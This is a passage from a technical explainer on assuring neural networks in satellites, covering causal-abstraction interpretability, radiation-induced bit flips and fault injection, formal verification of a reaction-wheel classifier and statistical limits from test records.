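Networks can also contain internal backups, which changing the inputs may not reveal. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In a task called indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its attention heads, called name movers, carry the right name to the output.

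When researchers disable the name movers, other heads take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether these backups compensate for the loss. The study removed the name movers and froze the known backups at their outputs from the intact network, so that they could not respond. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one then fell by a further 0.57 points. Freezing the eight heads selected by the study's own method instead lowered it by 0.90 points. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 points, but this estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

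An engineer who disables one unit of a monitor and sees no change therefore cannot conclude that the network never uses that unit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect measured by patching one component includes its interactions with others, which can make the component look more important than it is or hide it altogether. Patching pairs of components would expose some of these interactions, but a network with 1,000 units has almost half a million pairs to test.

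Causal links in a network also do not always form a causal chain. In the wheel monitor, changing h can silence the alarm. Lowering the worn wheel's temperature readings from 20 to 10 °C, with the current held at 0.25 amperes, changes h from 0 to 0.2. But this change lowers the score only to 0.13, and the alarm continues. Engineers who find one link from a sensor to a unit and another from the unit to the alarm still have to test the whole path.

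### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a network can get a perfect score. In large networks, a concept is usually spread across several units, so researchers first convert a layer's activations into new variables. They then swap one of these variables and convert the result back into activations. The function that converts activations into variables, called an alignment map, is usually linear, such as a rotation. A computer searches for the map with the highest interchange accuracy.

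*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can match any algorithm with the same inputs and outputs. Roughly, the assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and that the later layers can still produce every output. A flexible enough map can compute the proposed algorithm's answer and convert it back into activations that make the rest of the network give that answer. The match then comes from the map, so it isn't evidence of how the network works.

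Their experiments confirm this. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with Mary and John, as did the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. A supplier could likewise produce a perfect score for an untrained wheel monitor.

Most published work requires the map to be linear, which prevents this result. But there is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and a linear search would miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They found, however, that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so comparing a trained network with an untrained one can still be informative. A supplier could fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the monitor and report both scores. If the scores were about equal, they would not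 support the explanation.

Linear maps do not guarantee a unique explanation either. Sutter and colleagues cite other work from 2025 in which many algorithms align with the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a problem of identifiability, the statistical term for whether the evidence is enough to determine one answer. In one of its worked cases, adding interventions on single components restores a unique answer, much as changing one temperature reading does in the sensor example.

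The same work suggests that a coarser explanation can combine redundant causes into one variable. For the wheel monitor, engineers would merge A and B into "temperature" and would no longer need to determine which one the network uses. The explanation would be correct for every window in which the sensors agree, but it would hide the single point of failure. The decision to merge two variables should therefore depend on whether they can fail separately.

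Geiger, Harding and Icard would judge explanations largely by how well they generalise and predict. On this view, anyone who claims that an alarm "uses A" is also predicting how the alarm will behave in a window in which A is stuck cold. If the alarm behaves differently, the claim is wrong, however well it scored before.

### Outside the tested inputs

*How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that patching results apply only to the kinds of inputs tested. Swapping activations between a warm and a cold window finds the parts of the network that handle the difference between them. If both windows have the same wheel speed, for example, the swap gives no information about the parts that handle high wheel speeds.

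The definition is similarly limited, because an interchange intervention uses only activations that some real input produces, and the map has no meaning for others. If all the test windows lay between 0 and 20 °C, h would range from 0 to 0.4, and the test could not show whether the network still accounted correctly for thick lubricant at −30 °C.

Engineers can include the tested range in the explanation, as in "the monitor compares the current with its expected value, for wheels between 0 and 20 °C whose two sensors agree to within 2 °C". An onboard check can then flag windows outside that range. It has to check combinations of readings as well as single ones, because if the range included cold wheels, a reading of −30 °C would pass on its own, and only the difference between sensors A and B would reveal the stuck sensor.

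### Explanations that are partly right

An explanation may also fail on some inputs within the tested range. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an interchange accuracy of 70% means the explanation is mostly right or completely misleading.

The earlier *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which an explanation never failed. It treated 1,000 examples as points, joined two points if swaps between them worked in both directions, and searched for the largest group in which every point was joined to every other. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid because one failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same group.

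One proposal is to combine several simple causal models, using each only on inputs where it is faithful to the network. In a test of this approach, GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 of 12 and had added them all by layer 11. Between those layers, no single model was right for every input. A model that adds the first two numbers first was right for some inputs, while others needed a different order.

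Their algorithm tests every candidate on pairs of inputs. It picks the candidate that covers the largest group of inputs at a required accuracy, removes that group, and repeats. If no candidate can explain an input, the algorithm assigns it to a trivial model, which specifies only that the network produces the right answer, not how. Pîslar and colleagues call the proportion of inputs that a candidate explains the strength of the combined model. The trivial model alone would be perfectly faithful but have a strength of zero.

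A second task was to evaluate logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When perfect accuracy was required, single models explained at most half of the inputs, while one combination of models explained 75% and another 88%. When the required accuracy was 80%, combining models gave no advantage because single models already explained all the inputs.

For the wheel monitor, a combined explanation might be "uses sensor A above 5 °C, uses sensor B below −5 °C, unexplained in between". If 70% of windows fall in the warm range and 20% in the cold, its strength is 90%. Knowing where the other 10% lies is also useful, because engineers can treat the monitor as a black box there and rely on other protection.

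Pîslar and colleagues could list every possible input to their tasks, which nobody can do for telemetry. Their algorithm sorts only the listed inputs into groups, so engineers would also need a rule, such as the temperature limits above, that selects the right explanation for a new window in advance. They would have to test that rule on fresh windows, because with enough candidate models and freedom to divide the data, they could fit an explanation to chance patterns in the sample.

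### From language models to telemetry and control

Most of this evidence comes from language models, though Pîslar and colleagues also cite analyses of circuits in image networks. Exact abstractions exist for small networks that researchers built by hand. For example, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built one that takes two pairs of shapes and decides whether the shapes are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on language models, reports that most studies use ad-hoc evaluations and do not share theoretical foundations. None of the interchange and patching studies described here tested a flight controller or a telemetry monitor.

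Some older work on sequences is closer to telemetry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses studies from the 1990s that grouped the hidden states of recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next, and described the networks as finite-state automata. An automaton is a list of states with rules for moving between them. The written friction check is an automaton whose states are the counts of consecutive high readings, from zero to five.

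If a recurrent monitor had learned the same rule, engineers could test for the count directly. They would record its hidden state after three high readings, copy that state into a run with none, and then feed in two more high readings. If the copied state holds a count of three, the alarm should sound on the second. They could repeat this with states from other wheels and temperatures to check whether anything else in the copied state affects the alarm.

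Controllers need a different measure of agreement because their outputs are continuous. A network and a simple model would almost never command exactly the same torque. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction for such cases. Engineers choose a distribution of interventions, a measure of the distance between the two results, and a statistic, such as the average, to summarise the distances. The choice of statistic matters for safety. If the torques differ by 0.001 newton-metres in 99 swaps and by 0.05 in one, the average difference is only about 0.0015. The maximum, which other researchers have proposed, is 0.05, half the torque that the wheel in the earlier example needed for a hard turn.

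Suppose an explanation claims that layer 4 of the corrector represents the lost effectiveness of wheel 2. Engineers could test this by copying the layer's activations from a simulated flight with wheel 2 at half effectiveness into a flight with healthy wheels. If the claim is right, the correction for wheel 2 should come close to the nominal command, which is the ideal correction at half effectiveness. But the extra torque would turn the satellite, and the control loop would feed that motion back into the network's next inputs. To predict anything beyond the first time step, the explanation has to include the wheels and the satellite's motion, with separate variables for each step. Layer 4 also keeps adapting in flight, so an explanation that engineers confirmed before launch could become false as the layer's weights change.

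None of these studies reports that an aviation or space authority has accepted a causal abstraction as certification evidence. An applicant could document such an abstraction under EASA's objective on explanation methods, but that objective sets no minimum interchange accuracy.

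## Hardware faults that travel through a network

A hardware fault is much easier to specify than an explanation of a trained network, which engineers can't test until someone proposes what the network's units represent. If a stored bit flips from 0 to 1, anyone with a copy of the network can make the same change on the ground and trace its effects.

### Radiation in orbit

Energetic particles constantly pass through a satellite's electronics. As Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues explain in *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a particle frees electric charge in the silicon, and the charge collects in a transistor and causes a voltage spike. In a memory cell, the spike can flip the stored bit, which engineers call a single-event upset. The cell still works but holds the wrong value until something rewrites it. In a logic circuit, the spike is a brief pulse that matters only if a register captures it. A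 network's weights are particularly exposed because they stay in memory for the whole mission, while an activation exists for a fraction of a second.

Published upset rates for low Earth orbit vary widely. Tedeschi and colleagues give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ upsets per bit per day. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) uses about 10⁻⁶, and *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) estimates 10⁻⁵ for memory with 90-nanometre features. The health monitor's two million weights take up 64 million bits if the satellite stores them as 32-bit numbers. At the lowest rate, about one of those bits would flip each month, and at the highest, 640 would flip each day. Orbit, shielding and memory type all affect the rate, so a supplier needs a figure for the actual chip.

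Conventional flight software has the same problem. After an Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down without a command, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The evidence was preliminary, and according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*, EASA described a malfunctioning flight-control computer only as a possible contributing factor. Airbus found that reverting to the previous software version removed the risk, so whether corrupted data reaches a command can depend on the software as well as the chip.

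### One flipped bit, from weight to wheel

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit S, eight exponent bits E and 23 fraction bits F:

value = (−1)^S · 2^(E − 127) · 1.F

For 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and F is zero. Flipping the top exponent bit changes E to 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Many onboard networks save memory by storing weights as 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127 and are multiplied by a scale factor to recover the weights' values. At a scale of 1/128, the integer 64 represents a weight of 0.5. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns 64 into −64 and the weight into −0.5. This shift of 128 steps is the largest that a single bit flip can cause.

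Suppose one unit of the corrector multiplies a scaled pointing error of 0.2 by this weight. It then applies ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by 0.1 to get a torque correction. The nominal controller commands 0.050 newton-metres, and a healthy wheel can deliver up to 0.105.

| | No fault | Float flip | Float flip, clipped at 0.4 | Integer flip |
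|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | −0.5 |
| Activation | 0.1 | 3.4 × 10³⁷ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Correction (N·m) | 0.010 | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | 0.040 | 0 |
| Torque delivered (N·m) | 0.060 | 0.105 (wheel's limit) | 0.090 | 0.050 |

Without clipping, the float flip makes the wheel respond with full torque to any positive pointing error, however small. A clipping activation replaces every value above a limit with the limit, here the highest activation that engineers saw in testing. With clipping, the wheel applies 1.5 times the correct torque instead of full torque. A range check would instead reject the value, and the software could then drop the correction, send the nominal 0.050 and reload the weights. Neither method would detect the integer flip, because it produces an activation of zero, which is within the normal range.

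Range checks also have to handle NaN, the floating-point code for "not a number". If the top exponent bit flips in a weight between 1 and 2, E becomes 255 and the weight turns into infinity or NaN. Any test of whether NaN is greater than a number is false. If a monitor's alarm is set to go off when reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, it would not go off while the error was NaN. A range check that rejects values above the limit would also let NaN through, so engineers should write it to accept only values inside the range.

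### Injecting faults into a network

Fault injection is an intervention in the strict sense. In the example, engineers apply do(w = −0.5) and leave everything else unchanged, so the flip must have caused any difference in the output. They can also record every activation with and without the flip to see where the difference grows or disappears.

In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) injected faults into a simulated chip for 8-bit networks. For each image, they ran the simulation once without a fault, then repeated it with one bit flipped in a randomly chosen register at a random moment.

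| Network and task | Accuracy without faults | Highest chance that a flip changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three plain layers, handwritten digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet (convolutional), handwritten digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, colour photographs | 70.8% | about 30% |

Flips did the most damage in the accumulator, the register that adds up the products of weights and activations. It needs 32 bits and holds the sum for a long time, so a flip there can cause a larger error and is more likely to affect the result. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the answer. An "8-bit network" therefore still has vulnerable 32-bit parts, although they are few enough to protect individually. Jonckers and colleagues think the photograph network did worst because it was less certain of its answers, so smaller errors could change them.

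### Flips in a satellite anomaly detector

*Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (Greco, Cena and colleagues, 2025) tests a type of network meant for spacecraft telemetry. Real NVP learns a reversible conversion between telemetry and a simple probability distribution, which lets it calculate how likely a reading is. In each of its coupling layers, half the input passes through unchanged. Two small networks use that half to calculate a scale and a shift (the "translation") for the other half.

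The team trained the model on data from an electrical power system, then changed the model's weights, biases or layer outputs. They set values to zero, replaced them with random ones or flipped chosen bits. They measured the share of samples that the intact network classified correctly and the damaged one misclassified.

Bit flips in weights did far more damage than flips in biases. Flips in the fraction bits did no harm, and flips in the sign bit did less than flips in the exponent. Damage peaked at bit 25 (counting from 0 at the right-hand end), which is an exponent bit. The study links this peak to the typical size of the weights. In a weight of 0.1, for example, flipping bit 25 multiplies the value by 16, to 1.6. Bits 26 to 29 are already 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight almost to zero. Bit 30, the top exponent bit, was always 0, and setting it to 1 caused most of the fatal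 errors by producing infinity or NaN.

Bit flips in layer outputs did more damage than bit flips in stored values. Injecting zeros or random values into outputs did the most damage in the last layers. Networks with many layers but few units per layer were generally the least robust.

These results are good for ranking the bits and layers but of little use for predicting the effect of a single upset, because the team flipped a bit in 10% of the values in every layer at once. In a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs, that is about 102 of 1,024 weights. The paper gives its error rates only in plots, but reports that performance began to fall when zeros or random values replaced about 0.8% of a layer's values, or about eight weights in a layer of that size.

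Greco and colleagues did not test any added protection. The most robust activation function was the tanh at the end of the scale networks, which has a built-in limit that keeps its output between −1 and 1.

### Which protection helps

Range limits work well for floating-point networks. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) reports that its method, Ranger, made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient without reducing accuracy. Ma and Bloom found almost no benefit for 8-bit weights, where even the most damaging flips leave a weight within its normal range. In their simulations, the sign bit accounted for 55.5% of the damage from single flips and the next bit for 31.6%.

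Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits beside the data. The usual code adds eight bits to every 64 and can correct one flipped bit or detect two. The satellite also has to scrub the memory by regularly reading each word and writing back the corrected version before a second flip occurs. At 10⁻⁶ upsets per bit per day, the monitor's million 64-bit words would suffer a double flip about once a year with daily scrubbing and once in 26 years with hourly scrubbing. These figures assume that each particle flips one bit, but Ma and Bloom assume that a third of strikes flip several neighbouring bits. To guard against such strikes, designers spread neighbouring cells across different words.

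Fault-aware training aims to make the network itself tolerate faults. During training, Ma and Bloom blanked out blocks of inputs and weights or reversed the signs of some weights, and penalised the network whenever its prediction changed. They also trained each row of weights to follow a smooth pattern, so that onboard software could spot a value that broke the pattern and rebuild it from the others. The table gives median results over six prediction tasks, including estimating the remaining life of jet engines. An excess error of 1 means no improvement over an unprotected network.

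| Protection | Excess error, up to 1% of bits flipped | Excess error, full range | Weight storage | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1× | about 1× |
| Error-correcting memory | 0.49 | 0.99 | 1.125× | about 1× |
| Fault-aware training with repair | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1× | 2 to 2.5× |
| Three copies with a vote | – | – | 3× | 3× |

The method performs best over the full range of damage, but a satellite should never reach the high end of that range. At 10⁻⁶ upsets per bit per day, 1% of the bits would take 27 years to flip even if the weights were never reloaded. Error-correcting memory is the better choice where the hardware has it, but cheap commercial boards often don't. Each result is the median of 400 simulated patterns of damage, so it could hide a rare flip that ruins the output.

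*Glass Box at Orbit* points out that a vote among three copies fails if all three read the same corrupted weights, because they then agree on the wrong answer. Tedeschi and colleagues suit the protection to each part of their chip, which has error-correcting memory, a triplicated controller and two halves that can check each other's arithmetic. In simulation, the chip's redundant mode cut faulty runs by 96% but also speed by 48%, so the satellite would use it only for critical tasks.

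The corrector's adaptive layer is harder to protect. Its weights change in flight, so the satellite cannot restore them from a copy made before launch without losing what the layer has learned. Leakage, which pulls the weights towards zero, would eventually remove a huge value, but at a rate of 0.1 per second it would take almost 15 minutes to bring 1.7 × 10³⁸ down to 1. Error-correcting memory still works because it recalculates the check bits whenever a weight changes.

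### Networks in a particle beam

Simulated bit flips occur only where an engineer chooses to put them, which limits their realism, whereas a particle beam strikes every exposed part of the hardware. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a proton-beam test of a commercial board running Linux and an image classifier. The workload stopped seven times, and recovery took anything from restarting a program to cycling the power.

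Twice the board kept running but gave wrong answers. In one case it classified 61 images correctly and then output "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten test images showed a bird. The answers still arrived every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the kernel log showed no related error, and the memory test and power readings were normal. The team noticed the errors only because they knew the right answers. A satellite could run a similar check by regularly feeding its monitor a stored window of data from a worn wheel and confirming that the alarm sounds. Memon and colleagues suggest such known-answer tests but did not try them.

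They could not reconstruct how the fault had reached the output, because the experiment had not recorded the intermediate values. A corrupted weight or bias, a stuck accumulator or a damaged instruction could each have produced the same sequence. Jonckers and colleagues chose simulation for this reason. Researchers can trace the faults they inject, but they have to choose those faults themselves, so the faults may be less realistic than those a beam produces.

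Most faults that reach a classifier's output are harmless because they don't change the predicted class. Memon and colleagues cite an earlier neutron test in which 2,886 of 5,985 runs produced altered numbers but the right class, and only 46 produced a wrong class. The corrector lacks this protection because its output is a torque, which changes with every altered number.

Letting a network keep learning does not necessarily make it safer. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a small network kept learning in a neutron beam during six runs of about four hours each, and its accuracy dropped abruptly in two of them. The paper suggests that the drops came from faults outside the weight memory, which its fault-injection simulations had not covered.

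In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested a larger chip, built for Google's data centres, with protons and estimated that it would make one silent error per three million answers in low orbit. They consider this rate likely to be acceptable for running a trained model, but say that the effect on training needs further study. At one answer per second, the chip would give about ten wrong results a year, which might be too many for a component that can switch off a wheel.

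### Mode, rate and effect

For a flipped weight, engineers can supply all three things that a failure analysis (FMEA, or FMECA where it includes probability) asks for. The failure mode is a particular bit changing value, and replaying telemetry with that bit flipped shows the effect. The rate is

number of bits × upsets per bit × share of flips that cause the effect.

With 8-bit weights, the health monitor would have 16 million bits and, at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ upsets per bit per day, would suffer about three flips a year. If injection showed that 0.5% of flips silenced the alarm for a worn bearing, a flip would silence it about once in 68 years. At 10⁻⁶ upsets per bit per day, that would happen 29 times a year. The injection result is the same in both cases, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the upset rate.

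Beam tests measure a cross section, which is the number of events divided by the number of particles per square centimetre. Under their wider beam, Memon and colleagues measured 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² for wrong outputs. In an orbit with a billion similar protons per square centimetre each year (an invented figure), this would mean 0.16 wrong outputs a year. The estimate is based on two events, and its 95% interval is 0.02 to 0.59. Real orbits also contain particles of many kinds and energies, arriving from all directions. *Soft Error Rate in Space* (Zebrev, Samotaev and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for converting heavy-ion cross sections into error rates in orbit.

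For a small network, engineers can test every stored bit. James Murphy of Réaltra Space Systems told TechTalks' *Machine learning in space* that his company's satellite monitors have about 50,000 parameters. With 8-bit weights, that is 400,000 bits. Flipping each bit in turn and replaying 1,000 telemetry windows each time would take 400 million runs, or about 11 hours at 10,000 runs per second. This would identify every single-bit flip that suppresses or triggers an alarm in those windows.

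Memory faults can be listed because memory has a known number of bits, and engineers can calculate from physics how often they flip. No comparable list exists for the other causes of a learned component's errors. For example, nobody can list all the kinds of wear that are missing from the training data, or say how often each will occur. Even for hardware, the list covers only single flips in stored weights. It omits the 80 billion possible pairs of flips, as well as faults in the processor or operating system, which need separate tests.

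Fault injection also treats the intact network's output as correct. The photograph classifier that Jonckers and colleagues tested was wrong about 29% of the time without any fault, yet its intact output was the reference for every comparison. If the wheel monitor has learned to ignore worn bearings in the cold, error-correcting memory will preserve that mistake, and three healthy copies will all make it. A bit flip that restored the missing alarm would count as an error in such a comparison.

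## Guarantees from proof, testing and external limits

Fault injection takes the undamaged network's output as correct, so engineers have to check that output against a requirement separately. They can do this without explaining how the network works, either by proving that the output meets the requirement for every input in a given range or by testing the network on a sample of inputs. They can also surround the network with checks that keep the satellite safe when the network is wrong.

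### Calculating with ranges

For classifiers, engineers often try to prove local robustness, the property that a model's answer does not change for any input within a stated distance of a given one. For a network f, an input x and a distance ε, this means

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε in each channel i.

Such inputs are too numerous to test one by one, but a proof can cover them all by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a unit might compute relu(2a − b), with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The value of 2a − b is lowest when a is at its minimum and b at its maximum, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. It is highest in the opposite case, at 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so the unit's output also lies between 1.2 and 1.8, and the next layer takes that range as its input.

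The ranges tend to become too wide from layer to layer because this method treats each one as independent of the others. Suppose a second unit computes relu(a − b), which lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the network subtracts twice this value from the first unit's output. The ranges give a result between 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 and 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. But the a terms cancel, so the result always equals b, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the classification changed at −0.1, the network would be robust, but this calculation would fail to prove it.

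Splitting the input range can make the proof succeed. If engineers treat a from 0.9 to 1.0 and a from 1.0 to 1.1 as separate cases, the lower limit is 0 in both, which is above −0.1. Verification tools can also split on the ReLU units, each of which either passes on its sum or outputs zero. Once a tool fixes which of the two each unit does, the network is linear and its exact limits can be calculated. Ten units allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 100 units allow at most about 10³⁰. Good tools rule out most combinations early, but no known method is fast in every case. According to *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, any 3-SAT problem, a type of logic puzzle with no known fast general solution, can be written as a network verification problem.

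### A verified fault classifier for reaction wheels

Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, tried to prove local robustness for the friction classifier that Penacho Riveiros and colleagues developed. Most of that classifier is conventional code, which estimates friction and compares it with thresholds. It uses neural networks for only two types of anomaly, both involving sudden jumps in friction. In one type, each jump later reverses by about the same amount, and the other type covers the remaining jumps. The code sorts the jumps by size into a histogram, and a network with one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units decides whether the anomaly is absent or present at one of three levels of urgency.

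The team used Marabou, a verification tool that searches the permitted range for an input that the network classifies differently. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the network is robust over that range. Marabou may stop without an answer on larger networks, but it always reached one on these two.

No available tool could verify the Python code that turns telemetry into histograms. Longuet and colleagues therefore made ten disturbed versions of each recording, calculated their histograms, and used Marabou to search between the lowest and highest value in each bin. They used only recordings that the classifier had classified correctly before the disturbance.

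| Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|
| Random noise | The networks tolerated uniform noise best and Poisson noise worst; under strong Poisson noise, the likelihood of a missed anomaly reached 100% in some cases |
| Steady drift, as from an ageing sensor | Little effect on the classification |
| Missing data, from 0.1% to 50% of readings | Little effect for most classes |
| Scaling of the whole signal | Above 2%, a strong effect on the exact class, but much less on whether the networks detected an anomaly |

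The study plots the share of recordings proved robust but gives neither the percentages nor the run times of the proofs. For one recording of a low-urgency anomaly, noise of only 0.5% of the signal's amplitude was enough for Marabou to find a histogram that the network assigned to the middle level. The sensitivity to scaling matters in practice because a 2% error in the motor's torque constant K would scale the friction estimate by 2% at steady speed.

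Marabou's proofs are exact for the ranges it receives, but those ranges come from samples. If the value in a bin varied continuously, an eleventh disturbed recording would have a 2/11 (18%) chance of falling outside the range of the first ten. Histograms often stay the same under small disturbances, and the team saw little change in the ranges beyond ten repetitions, but a proof for the histograms still does not prove the same for the telemetry. The ranges may also allow combinations that no real recording has, such as the highest values of two bins together, so a counterexample may be a histogram that cannot occur.

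Longuet and colleagues also looked for larger regions in which the classification is certain without depending on sampled disturbances. They set limits on each bin's value and on the sum of these values weighted by bin number. For example, a histogram with 0.7 in bin 1 and 0.3 in bin 3 has a weighted sum of 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6. For the anomaly with reversing jumps, they used Marabou to prove that every histogram within the bin limits and with a weighted sum between 1.32 and 1.83 receives the low-urgency label. That region excluded 11% of the low-urgency recordings. A similar region for high urgency excluded none, and one for the absence of this anomaly excluded 1.3%. They found no such region for the middle level or for any class of the other anomaly.

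Onboard software could check with a few lines of code whether a histogram lies in one of these regions, and send any histogram outside them to a conventional check or to the ground. Engineers would know in advance what the network will output for histograms within a region. They would still need evidence that the output is correct, since an unfamiliar fault might produce a similar histogram.

Longuet and colleagues conclude that formal verification is mature enough for industrial use. A year earlier, ECSS warned in its handbook that verification becomes difficult even for shallow networks and may need more computing power than training, and it recommended sampling as a complement. The two views are compatible because the verified networks have only 10 hidden units each, while the health monitor on the example satellite has about two million parameters and 256 inputs.

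### Whole sets of trajectories

A controller's output affects its next input, so a proof about the network alone may give little assurance about where the spacecraft will go. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, was an early test case for neural network verification that showed this problem. Researchers compressed the large decision tables of an early prototype into small networks, which became a standard benchmark and were still used in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). But a study cited in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) found the compressed prototype unsafe when it analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft.

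ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) describes a project that puts a neural network into the equations of motion and calculates with whole sets of trajectories. The usual alternative, Monte Carlo simulation, tests many randomly chosen cases. ESA objects that this leaves the cases between them untested, and that networks can fail unexpectedly on particular inputs.

Instead of a single number, the simulation carries a polynomial that describes how the result depends on the starting conditions. Suppose δ is the error in a spacecraft's starting position, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and its closest distance to another spacecraft, in metres, is

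d = 10 + 2δ + 3δ² + r,

where r stands for everything the polynomial leaves out and is never larger than 0.1 in either direction. Ignoring r, simulations at δ = −1, 0 and 1 give 11, 10 and 15 metres, and all three miss the minimum of about 9.67 metres at δ = −1/3. With ranges, 2δ is at least −2, 3δ² is at least 0 and r is at least −0.1, so the distance is always at least 7.9 metres. This is enough if the mission requires 7 metres. If it requires 9, the controller is still safe, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

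A single polynomial can become inaccurate when the motion is strongly nonlinear. The usual remedy is automatic domain splitting. *Single-Impulse Reachable Set in Arbitrary Dynamics Using Polynomials* (2025) explains that the software estimates the size of the first omitted terms and splits the set of starting conditions in two when the predicted error exceeds a threshold. Halving the range typically cuts the error of a second-order polynomial by a factor of eight. Because the predicted error is only an estimate, ESA adds a deliberate overestimate of the remainder to make the final bound rigorous.

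ESA demonstrated the method on one spacecraft moving relative to another. The resulting map shows regions of starting conditions from which every trajectory meets the mission's tolerances. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) also combines domain splitting with polynomial bounds to assess a trained controller.

Some requirements concern an event whose time is unknown in advance. In *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks*, Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a spacecraft whose mass is uncertain by up to 5%. In at least 95% of cases, it must be moving at no more than 15 metres per second when it comes within 1 kilometre of an asteroid's surface. They solve the equations for the moment the spacecraft reaches that distance and obtain a polynomial for its state at that moment, from which they calculate statistics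 such as the average speed.

They tested this on networks for an asteroid landing, a 4.6-year interplanetary transfer and a drone race. The results are weaker than ESA's bounds in one respect, because the method only approximates the range over which the polynomial is reliable. In the drone case, the team also simplified the calculation by discarding trajectories that missed the gate, which a certifier would particularly want to examine.

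Proofs about controllers depend on further assumptions. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, point out that safety has to hold throughout operation, so a bound on the first hour of flight is not enough. They also address the finite precision of computer arithmetic. A proof about a network with 32-bit weights would not automatically cover the 8-bit version that flies. On the example satellite, layer 4 of the corrector also changes in flight, and a proof about the original weights does not cover the changed network. The error bound by Taheri and colleagues does allow for changing weights, under the assumptions discussed earlier.

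### A clean test record

Testing makes fewer demands on the network, because engineers can run it as it is, whatever its size. If each test independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 3/n limit used earlier for flight hours is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

For the health monitor's 120,000 test samples, the 3/n limit gives the earlier figure of one false alarm in 40,000 windows, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per window. This assumes that every sample was an independent window and that none caused an alarm. A single false alarm would raise the limit to about 4.7/n. If engineers then corrected the network and repeated the same tests, they could not use the 3/n limit again, because they would have fitted the network to those tests.

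Telemetry windows are rarely independent. The monitor's windows contain 16 samples, so if each started one sample after the last, neighbours would share 15 samples. Engineers could cut only 7,500 non-overlapping windows from 120,000 samples, which raises the limit on the false-alarm rate to 4 × 10⁻⁴. At 5,400 windows a day, that would allow about two false alarms a day.

Even separate windows can depend on the same conditions. At one sample a second, 120,000 samples cover 33 hours, or 20 orbits of 100 minutes. If false alarms came mainly from something that happens once per orbit, such as the temperature change when the satellite leaves the Earth's shadow, the engineers would have only 20 independent tests, and the limit on the false-alarm rate would be about 14% per orbit.

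The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose 1,200 of 120,000 independent windows came from cold wheels. Even with no failures among them, the failure rate for cold wheels could be as high as 3/1,200 = 0.25%. If half of all windows later came from cold wheels, the overall rate could be about 0.125%, fifty times the limit from the original test. If the test contained no worn wheels below −20 °C, it would set no limit on how often the monitor misses wear at those temperatures.

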